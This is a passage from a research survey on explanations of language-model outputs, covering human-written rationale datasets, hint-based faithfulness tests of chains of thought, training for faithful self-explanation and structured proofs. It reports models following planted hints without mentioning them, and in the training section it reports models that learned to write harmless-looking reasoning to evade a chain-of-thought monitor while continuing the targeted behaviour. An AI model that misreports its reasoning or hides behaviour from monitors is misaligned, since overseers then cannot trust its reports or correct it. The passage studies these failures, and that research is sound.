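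Free-text explanations are hard to test. The sentence "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" isn't in the input, so it can't be tested by deleting it, as a highlight can. To test whether it explains a network's output, someone first has to decide what it implies about other inputs. For example, would the output change if the premise put the dog on a lawn, or said that the owner had built a track in the yard? Two readers may answer differently, and so disagree about whether the network's behaviour fits the explanation.

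### Two collections of human reasons

Camburu and colleagues collected explanations for about 570,000 sentence pairs. Workers first marked the essential words, then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. They also had to include words they hadn't marked, because a correct explanation has to link the marked ones. Each explanation had to make sense by itself, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women." For entailment, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis missing from the premise, but for neutral and contradiction, one good reason was enough.

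This difference helps explain the high error rate on entailment pairs. Workers had an incentive to write little, and they often gave only one of several required reasons. When the hypothesis repeated most of the premise, many just repeated it again.

*Common Sense Explanations*, or CoS-E, had fewer controls. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced this dataset of explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. In one example, the question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the correct answer is "have fun". The worker's explanation was "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Workers had to mark at least one word of the question and write at least four words that didn't merely copy the question or an option. Only one worker explained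 each answer.

The instructions also confused explaining a network's prediction with explaining the correct answer. Workers had to say why "the predicted output" was the most appropriate answer, but they were given the correct answer, not one predicted by a network. When workers struggled to give a direct reason, they often ruled out the wrong options instead.

In the second version of CoS-E, Wiegreffe and Marasović found the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" attached to 529 different questions, nearly 5% of the dataset. They think a single worker was probably responsible. The sentence has four words, the minimum needed to pass the length check. According to their review, some researchers consider the dataset unusable because of problems like this.

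Careful workers also write very different explanations of the same label. Camburu and colleagues measured this with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap in words and phrases. Workers' explanations of the same pair scored only 22.51 against each other. Their trained generator's sentences scored 22.40 against the workers', so by this measure the generator was about as good as a person. But when they graded its sentences by hand, using only cases where the predicted label was right, only 34.68% were correct. Resemblance to a human explanation is therefore poor evidence that a sentence justifies the label, and no evidence of how the network reached its output.

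### Beside, after or before the answer

Whether a text can explain an output depends partly on where the text comes from. Consider first a separate generator trained on human reasons, like the component that Camburu and colleagues added to InferSent. Training minimised

*L* = *α* *L*(label) + (1 − *α*) *L*(explanation),

with *α* = 0.6. The first loss measures how far the predicted label is from the correct one, and the second measures how far the generated sentence is from the worker's. Neither compares the sentence with what the classifier did. So training rewards good justifications of the correct label, and a sentence could match the classifier's process only by luck or as a side effect of the features that the two components share.

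To show that such a sentence explains the output, a researcher would need evidence that the sentence changes when what the classifier relies on changes. The researcher could test this by attaching the same kind of generator to two classifiers, one that relies on the "sleeping" shortcut and one that compares the sentences. If both generators produce the explanation that a man who is inspecting something is awake, at least one of them isn't describing how its classifier reached the output.

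Camburu and colleagues also tested the reverse order, in which a generator writes the explanation first and a second network predicts the label from it without receiving the original sentences. In the better version of this design, label accuracy fell from 83.96% to 81.71%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 64.27%. The second network's output must depend on the explanation. However, the generator may determine the label on some other basis and then write a sentence that reveals it, a weakness shared by networks that select a highlight before predicting.

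A large language model needs no separate generator, since it can write a self-explanation after its answer. The model produces text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the text before it, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't have caused it. The explanation may still be true, just as a person can correctly report afterwards why they did something, but only if the answer really depended on the factors it names. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, call this explanatory faithfulness. They distinguish it from causal faithfulness, which requires that the answer depend on the explanation itself.

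A chain of thought can have causal faithfulness because the model writes it before the answer and then uses it as input. But the model may settle on an answer early and then write steps that lead to it. Even a text that affects the answer may do so for reasons unrelated to its meaning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved problems they had previously failed once they could fill the space before the answer with meaningless tokens, such as dots. The dots helped to cause the correct answer, perhaps by giving the model more room to compute, but they don't explain it. For a chain of thought to explain an output, the answer has to depend on what the steps mean. If a model is calculating a triangle's perimeter, for example, changing "the hypotenuse is 13" to "the hypotenuse is 14" should increase its answer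 by 1.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

One way to test a free-text explanation is to measure its simulatability, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the network's outputs. The simplest version is the forward simulation mentioned earlier. An explanation can get a perfect score on this test by just restating the answer. If the explanation of the hamburger answer were "The answer is 'have fun'," the observer would guess correctly every time but learn nothing about how the network works.

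Human explanations often reveal the answer. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from a worker's explanation without the two sentences, and it was right 96.83% of the time. In CoS-E, 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer. Rajani and colleagues found that a network that received the explanation and the three options, but not the question, chose correctly in 84.5% of cases, compared with 63.8% for a network that received the question and no explanation.

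The explanations may still be good despite these numbers, because a good reason for a conclusion usually lets a reader work out the conclusion. But the wording can also reveal it, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person." If the premise is that a woman is in the park, this sentence explains both why "A person is in the park" is an entailment and why "There is no person in the park" is a contradiction, so it doesn't reveal the label. A worker could explain the contradiction equally well by writing that there cannot be no person in the park if a woman is there, which does reveal the label.

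Rajani and colleagues' results suggest that much of the benefit of explanations comes from words they share with the answer options. Accuracy was 89.8% with the question and the full set of explanations, but fell to 67.6% with only the explanations that shared no word with any option. With no explanations, it was 63.8%. The restriction also left fewer explanations to learn from, which may account for part of the drop to 67.6%.

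*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that adjusts for this problem. Another precaution is to tell the observer the network's answer at the start and ask the observer to predict its answer to a different input. The explanation then cannot leak the original answer, and it can help only by indicating how the network responds when the input changes.

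### Planting a hint

Researchers can also plant a cause and check whether the text mentions it. A typical test works as follows:

1. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say A.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a hint that points to another option, such as "I think the answer is C."
3. If the model now answers C, the researcher checks whether its explanation or chain of thought mentions the hint.

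The score is the share of switched answers for which the text mentions the hint. The two runs differ only in the hint, so we can infer without looking inside the network that the hint caused any switch that isn't a random fluctuation.

Turpin and colleagues used a less obvious hint in 2023. They reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong. Their chains of thought gave reasons for the wrong option and never mentioned the pattern. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, but elsewhere they describe the 36% as the share of answers that changed.

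Both models are now obsolete, and later tests used models trained to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning for No Reason* summarises experiments in which Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models often followed the hints without mentioning them. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite Chua and Evans, who found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning training may therefore have helped, but the gap between the two DeepSeek-R1 results shows that the rate depends heavily on the test. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, planted hints in more than 9,000 test cases and also reports that models systematically underreported them.

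These tests count only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every hint would get full marks even if half of them had no effect on its answers. The tests also depend on models being easy to mislead. Mayne and colleagues argue that models are becoming harder to mislead as they improve, which leaves fewer changed answers to examine. A model that never followed a hint could not be scored, although its explanations might still be false.

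Zaman and Srivastava raise a more fundamental objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to Barez and colleagues that first appeared in December 2025. They argue that leaving out a hint makes a chain of thought incomplete, not necessarily unfaithful, because any short text has to leave out most of a network's computation. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, many of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, including more than half of them in some models.

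An omission isn't a falsehood, but whether it matters depends on which question the text is supposed to answer. If the model chooses A without the hint and C with it, the hint is the difference between the two cases, so an explanation that omits it doesn't answer why the model chose C rather than A. The hint may only partly explain why the model chose C rather than D, and the steps in the chain may supply the rest. A chain that fails the hint test therefore leaves one important contrastive question unanswered, but some of its steps may still have affected the model's choice.

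Some free-text explanations are false, not just incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem given to a model with a hint that the answer is 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine of 0.8 became 4/5 and then, without justification, 4. An analysis of the model's internals found that these steps had little effect on the answer, although the derivation presented them as the way the model reached it.

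### Barez and colleagues' case against chains of thought

Barez and colleagues use results like these to argue that a chain of thought should not count as an interpretability method by itself. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as an interpretability method. On their account, a chain of thought is faithful only if it meets three conditions. Its steps must be sound by the usual standards of reasoning. They must also be causally relevant, so a step doesn't belong in the chain if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. And the chain must include all the relevant causes of the answer.

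Their main example is a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The chain of thought computes a hypotenuse of 13 cm and adds the sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 without mentioning where it came from, the chain is incomplete. In another variation, the chain gives the hypotenuse as 16 but later adds 13 and gets the correct perimeter. A reader who followed the written steps would not get 30, so some of the computation must have happened outside the text. Arcuschin and colleagues documented silent corrections of this kind.

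The soundness condition is odd because it excludes accurate reports of bad reasoning. If a network answers "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "sleeping", a chain of thought that gives this reason is faithful in the usual sense but not in Barez and colleagues' sense. Developers would most like to have this kind of report, so it seems better to treat soundness as a separate property of the justification.

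The relevance condition is also hard to test, because a model may have several routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues say that a model still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted, and they conclude that the model wasn't relying on that step. But they also describe a "Hydra effect", in which one route takes over when another is blocked. If that happened here, the step may have contributed to the answer before it was deleted.

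They argue that chains of thought go wrong because language models process each piece of text with many components in parallel, while a chain of thought gives one step after another. When a model divides 24 by 3, it may simultaneously recall the fact, recognise part of the multiplication table for 8 and carry out a division. A text that describes only the division leaves out the other two. This is a good reason to expect chains of thought to be incomplete, but not to expect their contents to be false. The model also reads its own steps, and in a long calculation it may need the intermediate results it has written. The text is then part of the computation as well as a report on it.

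Barez and colleagues partly allow for this. They don't require the text to include every internal operation, and they consider a chain of thought partly transparent if it causally affects the answer, even if it omits other causes. They recommend no longer treating chains of thought as sufficient evidence without further checks. This advice is more modest than their title, and the planted-hint results support it well.

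### Do explanations help predict a model's behaviour?

Planted hints reveal failures but don't show how much information an ordinary explanation contains, which Mayne and colleagues measure directly. Suppose a model has decided whether a patient has heart disease and explained its decision. An observer, another language model, receives the patient's description and the decision, then predicts what the first model will decide about a second patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. The observer makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it.

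If Acc(without) and Acc(with) are the observer's accuracies in the two conditions, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (Acc(with) − Acc(without)) / (1 − Acc(without)).

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The observer got 30% of cases wrong at first, and the explanations removed three-tenths of those errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, although it affects only a third as many cases. A fall from 0.70 to 0.64 gives −0.20, which means the explanations were harmful on average. When the observer is already nearly perfect, the denominator is tiny, so a few lucky guesses can change the score a lot.

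Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas. Both questions in each pair were real entries in the data, which avoids the strange inputs that artificial edits can produce. The researchers averaged the results over five observers.

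Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The results were similar when the observers received chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. The normalized gain varied much more between datasets, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation was highly misleading, meaning that it led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The smallest models had the highest rates. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, so that principle alone did not determine its first decision.

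In the income data, misleading explanations were more likely when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did, so they did not seem to hide social bias in particular. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the factors that matter for the task.

### From prediction to faithfulness

These results show that self-explanations contain useful information about behaviour. Mayne and colleagues also argue from them that self-explanations are faithful, but a plausible explanation from any source might help the observer by listing the considerations that a competent model would probably take into account. They tested this possibility by replacing each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

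| Family of the model being predicted | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from a model with no access to the first model's computation still gave about nine-tenths of the gain in prediction, so most of the predictive value doesn't require the explainer to know anything about the process it is explaining.

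The borrowed explanations may still be true. If two models weigh chest pain and age in much the same way, a true account of one will be true of the other. But an explainer could achieve a high gain just by guessing well. The remaining few points are better evidence of self-knowledge, though they may reflect a model's general tendencies more than the particular case. A model that usually gives a lot of weight to age might mention age whenever it explains a diagnosis, even when something else decided it.

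Conversely, a faithful explanation can fail to help an observer. It would give the observer no gain, and so score zero, if the observer could not read it or already expected everything it said.

So better prediction is evidence of faithfulness if "faithful" means that the explanation correctly indicates how outputs depend on inputs, which is how Mayne and colleagues use the word. It doesn't support claims about the internal process, as the case of the copy showed. The gain in prediction is also an average, so a model with a gain of 30% may still give a completely misleading explanation to the next patient. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested models that had no obvious reason to misreport their reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that have one.

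### Training models to explain themselves better

Training might make self-explanations more faithful, but the choice of reward matters. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which the reward depended partly on a monitor's assessment of the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing the behaviour that the monitor was supposed to catch. Rewarding text that looks right can therefore make explanations less faithful. Two recent studies instead based the reward or the training examples on the model's own behaviour.

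*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, used the one-word explanations described in the section on highlights. They are not full free-text reasons, but the training method could in principle apply to those too. For each input *x* with predicted label *ŷ*, the researchers blanked out one word *w* at a time and measured the fall in probability,

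*I*(*w*) = *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *x* without *w*).

They based the explanation that the model should have given on the word with the largest fall. Then they trained two versions of Tulu 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such explanations for each setting. An explanation passed the test if editing the input accordingly changed the model's prediction.

Across two model sizes, three tasks and three styles of explanation, 15 of the 18 scores rose after training and three fell. For example, when the larger model listed the most important word in a tweet as its explanation, the share of explanations that passed the test rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. Training on correct labels instead had little or no benefit, so the improvement seems to come from the explanations. But even after training, only one of the 18 scores exceeded 50%. In a check on tweets, only 30% to 44% of the training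 examples themselves passed the test, partly because changing a single word often isn't enough to change a prediction. Since both the training and the test relied on changing words, the models may also have learned to imitate one attribution method.

In July 2026, Cheah and colleagues trained models to explain their answers in ordinary sentences. They altered a question by inserting a random word, such as "secretly," or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." The model answered the question with and without the insertion, then explained its answer to the altered version. The reward was 1 if the insertion changed the answer and the explanation mentioned it, or if the insertion made no difference and the explanation left it out. Otherwise the reward was 0.

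The measure of success is the correlation, over a whole dataset, between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation. Suppose 100 insertions changed the answer and 100 did not. If the explanations mention 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, the correlation is 0.6. A model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would score zero. This corrects a flaw in hint tests that look only at influential hints, which can't detect a model that mentions everything.

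| Model and type of insertion | Test set, before and after training | Unfamiliar datasets, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3 8B, opinions | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen3 8B, random words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |

Training clearly worked on the kinds of question the models had practised. For opinions, some of the improvement carried over to datasets not used in training, but for random words hardly any did. Training on one type of insertion also did little for the other. The largest such gain on the test sets was Llama's, from 0.048 to 0.178 on random words after training on opinions. Cheah and colleagues describe this as transfer from random words to opinions and build an argument on it, but their results table shows transfer from opinions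 to random words. Training on random words raised Llama's score on opinions only from 0.038 to 0.057.

They also tried ordinary supervised training to teach models to say whether an insertion had changed their answers. The models got better at answering this yes-or-no question but still didn't mention the influence when they explained their answers. Detecting an influence and reporting it unprompted are apparently separate skills, and a model may need training in both.

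Two problems make it unclear how much of the improvement is real. First, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the answers before training began, and kept using those records as the model changed. Some of the records may no longer have been true of the trained model, and they didn't measure how many. Second, their program counts an explanation as mentioning an insertion if it contains the inserted word. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the model has to choose what Remy will do next. It first chose the option that Remy would give directions in an organized fashion. After the researchers inserted "tutorially" before "organized", it switched to the option that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. One trained model's explanation was that Remy would continue "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially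 fashion." This earned the full reward because it contains the word, but it doesn't say that the word changed the answer, and it contradicts the option the model had just chosen.

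## Structured explanations

A free-text sentence can contain the right word without making the right claim about it, as the "tutorially" explanation did. Structured explanations limit the writer with rules, which may fix the number of sentences, the source of the facts, the connecting phrases, or how one sentence follows from others.

The rules have little in common. Wiegreffe and Marasović find no single definition of a structured explanation and describe each dataset's format separately. Their list includes one dataset whose explanations are groups of highlighted words and another whose explanations are single facts. They also count WorldTree and eQASC, two collections of explanations for science questions, as structured, but *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation* (2023) excludes both because neither has a unified form.

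### Chains, graphs, triples and trees

The simplest structured explanation is a chain of facts. In the dataset QASC, every chain has two facts, which people chose from a collection of science sentences. *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas, 2021) gives an example where the question is what differential heating of air can be harnessed for and the answer is electricity production. The chain is "Differential heating of air produces wind. Wind is used for producing electricity." The dataset R4C applies the idea to questions about passages of text. It has three crowd-written explanations for each of 4,588 questions, according to the online list *Structured Explanations*.

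WorldTree's explanations are graphs that link facts if they share words. One question asks which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. The explanation has six facts. Three of them are that a plant's seed type is an inherited characteristic, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. The other three connect the terms by stating that a bean plant is a plant, a plant is an organism, and "trait" means "characteristic".

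In semi-structured text, the rule covers only part of each sentence. In *COPA-SSE*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to explain everyday causes and effects in three-part statements. Workers wrote the first and last parts freely and chose the relation between them from a list drawn from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. To explain why a dead flashlight led someone to replace the batteries, one worker wrote "Batteries is used for flashlights", "Power is created by batteries" and "Replacing batteries is a way of restoring power." When one of the researchers tried to connect "battery" with "replace" using only facts already in ConceptNet, the path included irrelevant ones. The format doesn't guarantee relevance either. To explain why someone went for a walk when the rain subsided, another worker wrote "The rain has a fresh smell," which fits the format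 but received one of the lowest ratings.

An entailment tree also shows which facts support which conclusion. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset of 1,840 such trees. In one step, two facts, that a mirror is a kind of reflective object and that a reflective object reflects light waves, together entail that a mirror reflects light waves. That conclusion can serve as a premise higher up the tree, and the conclusion of the last step is a statement of the question and its answer. The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps, and took trained annotators about 20 minutes to build.

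### Who sang the theme song?

Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, use a format based on linguistics to explain answers found in a passage. Wiegreffe and Marasović's example of a structured explanation is a QED question, "Who sang the theme song from Russia With Love?", with the answer Matt Monro. Applied to this question, the format gives three steps:

1. *Sentence selection.* The relevant sentence is "The theme song was composed by Lionel Bart … and sung by Matt Monro."
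2. *Referential equality.* "The theme song from Russia With Love" in the question and "The theme song" in the sentence refer to the same thing.
3. *Entailment.* With X for the song and ANSWER for the singer, "X was composed by Lionel Bart and sung by ANSWER" entails "ANSWER sang X".

Each step can fail separately. If the answer were Lionel Bart, the first two steps would stay the same but the third would fail, because composing a song doesn't entail singing it. If the passage were about another film, the second step would fail, because the sentence doesn't name the film. A highlight of the sentence would look the same in all these cases.

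The format requires one sentence that entails the answer once a reader knows what its words refer to. Among the questions with a correct short answer in the passage, 77% had such a sentence. Most of the others needed several sentences.

### When a template is empty

People also write explanations in fixed patterns when no rule requires it. In e-SNLI, for example, some workers explained neutral pairs by writing "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]." Camburu and colleagues considered such explanations uninformative, so they compiled a list of templates (56 by Wiegreffe and Marasović's count) and collected new explanations for the 11% of the dataset where a worker's text nearly matched one.

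In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) found that the explanations still largely followed 28 templates, each specific to one label. Of these, 13 are for entailment (such as "X is a type of Y"), 6 for neutral ("not all X are Y") and 9 for contradiction ("X is the opposite of Y"). The researchers had not asked for these templates, which they call "a natural consequence of the task" and of the dataset.

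The templates "Just because … doesn't mean …" and "… implies …" are on both lists, as uninformative on the first and as normal on the second. A completed template explains the label if it states a connection that could hold for other pairs, but not if it only restates the label for this pair. In one pair, a woman plays the violin in the premise and an instrument in the hypothesis. Joining the whole premise and the whole hypothesis with "implies" would give a sentence that is true exactly when the label is correct, so it would add nothing to the label. The worker instead wrote "A violin is an instrument", which a reader can check without knowing the label and which also applies to other pairs that mention violins.

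Some cases fall in between. In one example, the premise is that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that he is touching a truck. A worker explained, "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." This repeats nearly everything, but it leaves out the vest, so it at least applies to anyone who leans over a truck. It doesn't explain why leaning over a truck involves touching it.

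An explanation that fills a template with well-chosen words can also be false. One of Camburu and colleagues' networks correctly labelled a pair of sentences as a contradiction and explained that "One can not be looking and eating simultaneously." The graders gave this no credit, since people can do both at once. But a specific false claim is still easier to correct than an empty one.

Automatic filters don't capture this distinction exactly. *NILE* (2020), which also generates explanations for this task, drops every training example whose explanation contains the whole premise or the whole hypothesis. If the premise is "A man naps on a bench" and the hypothesis is "A man is asleep", the filter would drop "Napping is a kind of sleep, so a man is asleep," even though that explanation states the connection.

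Camburu and colleagues' remark about the task is convincing for natural language inference. The label names a relation between two sentences, so an explanation has to relate part of one to part of the other, and English has a limited number of short ways to do that. There is less reason to expect standard templates for a moral dilemma. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend first finding out how people explain a task, then building any natural structure into the instructions. If Camburu and colleagues had done this for e-SNLI, "A violin is an instrument" would have been a structured explanation. So whether a sentence counts as structured or free text depends partly on how researchers collected it, which may not be clear from the sentence itself. The online list classes COPA-SSE as structured but notes that its creator considers it not very rigid and also usable as free text.

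### Checking the steps

A regular form makes explanations easier to check, sometimes automatically. The 2019 study used the 28 templates to look for contradictions between a system's own explanations. The system was the one described earlier that writes an explanation first and then predicts the label from the explanation alone. The search worked as follows:

1. A program matches an explanation to a template and rewrites it with a template for another label. "Snowboarding is done outside" becomes "Snowboarding is not done outside."
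2. A separate network receives the premise and the rewritten explanation, and proposes a hypothesis that might lead the system to produce that explanation.
3. The system receives the premise with the new hypothesis, and the program checks whether it does.

Given the premise that a guy is snowboarding in midair, the system labelled "A guy is outside in the snow" as entailment, explaining that snowboarding is done outside. It then labelled "The guy is outside" as a contradiction, explaining that snowboarding is not done outside. Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 540 distinct pairs of inconsistent explanations. In a check of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases. The researchers had found none when they read 50 explanations themselves. The system's labels depend on its explanations, but that didn't prevent false explanations.

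Valentino and colleagues applied a stricter test, checking whether human explanations are logically valid arguments for the answer. They treated the explanation and any background in the question as premises, and the correct answer as the conclusion. For e-SNLI, they used only entailment pairs, with the original premise as an additional premise and the hypothesis as the conclusion. Annotators trained in semantics then translated each argument into formal logic and sorted the explanations into five classes. The table gives percentages, rounded to whole numbers.

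| Class | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, with every premise needed | 12 | 18 | 31 | 20 |
| Valid, with redundant premises | 27 | 8 | 31 | 22 |
| Invalid, but a plausible extra premise would make it valid | 39 | 22 | 18 | 26 |
| Logical error | 6 | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| No discernible argument | 16 | 35 | 10 | 20 |

On average, only 42.33% of the explanations were valid. The figures are approximate. The two annotators agreed on 72% of the explanations they both classified. The study describes samples of 100 per dataset, but its unrounded percentages for QASC and e-SNLI fit samples of only 51 explanations each.

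The bean plants show how a sensible explanation can fail. The explanation says that the environment affects acquired characteristics:

acquired(*w*) → affected(*w*).

Seed type is not acquired, but it doesn't follow that seed type is unaffected. That would require the reverse,

affected(*w*) → acquired(*w*),

which says that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics. Valentino and colleagues allow this reading, since everyday generalisations are often vague about direction. But the question concerns *changes* in the environment, and no fact says that whatever a change in the environment affects, the environment affects too. They therefore put the explanation in the third class. Hempel and Oppenheim would call it incomplete in the harmless sense, because anyone can supply the missing part.

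A QASC explanation has a more serious fault. The question is what group chordates belong to, and the answer labelled correct is vertebrates, because both have a closed circulatory system. This argument is invalid because a shared trait doesn't make one group part of another, just as having four legs doesn't make a table a dog. The answer is also backwards, since vertebrates are a group of chordates. Checking the argument can therefore reveal a wrong label.

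The free-text dataset had a higher share of valid arguments than the two structured ones, so structure doesn't guarantee validity. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the science questions need more reasoning and QASC allows only two facts. Half of e-SNLI's valid arguments also had redundant premises, often because the explanation just repeated the conclusion. An argument that repeats its conclusion is valid, so an explanation can be valid and still be an empty template.

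A valid argument may also fail to provide a contrastive explanation, which shows why one multiple-choice option is correct rather than the others. One QASC question asks what plants require for reproduction. The official answer is animals, because animals probably disperse the seeds, but the other options include sunlight and nutrients. Valentino and colleagues judged that 49.02% of the QASC explanations and 26.53% of the WorldTree ones failed to rule out another plausible option.

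Steps that people can check don't help much if people don't check them carefully. Lamm and colleagues asked 354 people to judge whether answers to questions were correct. Their accuracy was 67.5% when they saw only the passage with the answer marked, 69.7% when the sentence containing the answer was also marked, and 70.2% when the matching references were marked too. Marking the references helped people most in noticing wrong answers, but they still accepted about 71% of all answers after being told that about half were wrong. The researchers made the explanations by hand, so the study tested how useful the format could be, not whether a network's explanations were faithful.

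### Proofs written after the answer

An explanation can be unfaithful even if every step is valid and relevant, because an argument is valid whether or not the network used it. For example, a separate program could write a flawless tree for the network that labels pairs from the hypothesis alone: the man is inspecting a uniform, anyone inspecting something is awake, and nobody who is awake is sleeping, so the man isn't sleeping. The first step comes from the pair's premise, which the network never received.

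EntailmentBank's models receive the correct answer as part of their input, so the explanations they write can't change it. Dalvi and colleagues describe a question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, with the answer "no". The model's tree included the step "the person outside can see the person in the dark room," which contradicts the answer. The tree format makes this error easy to find.

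*METGEN* (2022) builds the tree one step at a time. Separate modules combine sentences by deduction or generate a missing premise, and a search keeps the most promising partial trees until one of them proves the hypothesis. These steps produce the tree but not the answer, because the hypothesis already contains the answer.

In the terms Cheah and colleagues introduced in 2026, a tree of this kind might have explanatory faithfulness, if a network that chose the answer happened to rely on the same facts, but it can't have causal faithfulness. A system could give its trees some causal faithfulness by building one for every answer option and choosing the option with the best tree, because the answer would then depend on the trees. It might still depend on the wrong feature of the trees, for instance if the scoring favoured those that repeat many words from the question.

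Lamm and colleagues call an explanation faithful if changing it changes the output accordingly, and they say that their own models' explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful. One part of the model chooses the answer, and another then finds the matching references. Training on both tasks together raised answer accuracy from 73.4% to 74.5%, so learning to find references apparently helps the model answer. That doesn't show that the references in a particular explanation led to the answer.

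They nevertheless think that QED could support faithful explanations, because a sentence stops answering a question once the two no longer refer to the same thing. But a network may still output an answer from a sentence that no longer answers the question. If someone changed the passage to be about the theme song of another film, a network that selects the name after "sung by" would still output "Matt Monro". Such edits are a good test of whether the second step of the explanation describes what the network does.

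### Running the explanation

Another approach is to make the system compute its answer by running the structure. A neural module network does this with small networks, called modules, each with a named job. The arrangement of the modules depends on the question. To find out how many dogs in a photograph are black, the network might run *find dogs*, then *keep the black ones*, then *count*.

The answer depends on these modules, but they may not perform the tasks they are named for. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) found that the modules' intermediate outputs differed from the expected ones, and concluded that the network's structure did not faithfully explain its behaviour.

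Suppose the photograph shows two black dogs, a brown dog and a white cat. If *find dogs* finds all four animals, the next module keeps the two black ones and the count is still right. The explanation lists the steps in the correct order but describes the first one incorrectly. If the cat were black, the system would answer three instead of two.

Subramanian and colleagues made the modules much more faithful, with little loss of accuracy, by adding supervision during training and carefully choosing their design. But even a module that finds only dogs is a neural network, so if it mistakes a fox for a dog, the structure shows where the error occurred but not why.

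Ordinary programs avoid this problem within each operation, because people have defined exactly what each one does. In some systems, a language model therefore writes a program or a set of logical formulas, and conventional software runs the program or searches for a proof. For the race-dog pair, a model might write

Track(*d*, *t*),

∀*x* ∀*s* (Track(*x*, *s*) → ¬Yard(*x*, *s*)),

Yard(*d*, *t*).

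The first formula represents the premise, the second encodes the rule that nothing can be on the track and in the yard at the same moment, and the third represents the hypothesis. The repeated *d* and *t* stand for the same dog and the same moment. The first two formulas imply ¬Yard(*d*, *t*), which contradicts the third, so the solver reports a contradiction. Without the second formula, it would find none.

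This proof helps produce the answer, and it completely explains how the system got from the formulas to the label, but not how it got from the sentences to the formulas. The solver would derive the same contradiction if "Track" and "Yard" were called P and Q. Because the names don't affect the proof, a reader has to trust that the model chose them to match the sentences. Subramanian and colleagues' objection therefore applies to programs as well, since a program would still run if a variable called "dogs" contained the number of all the animals.

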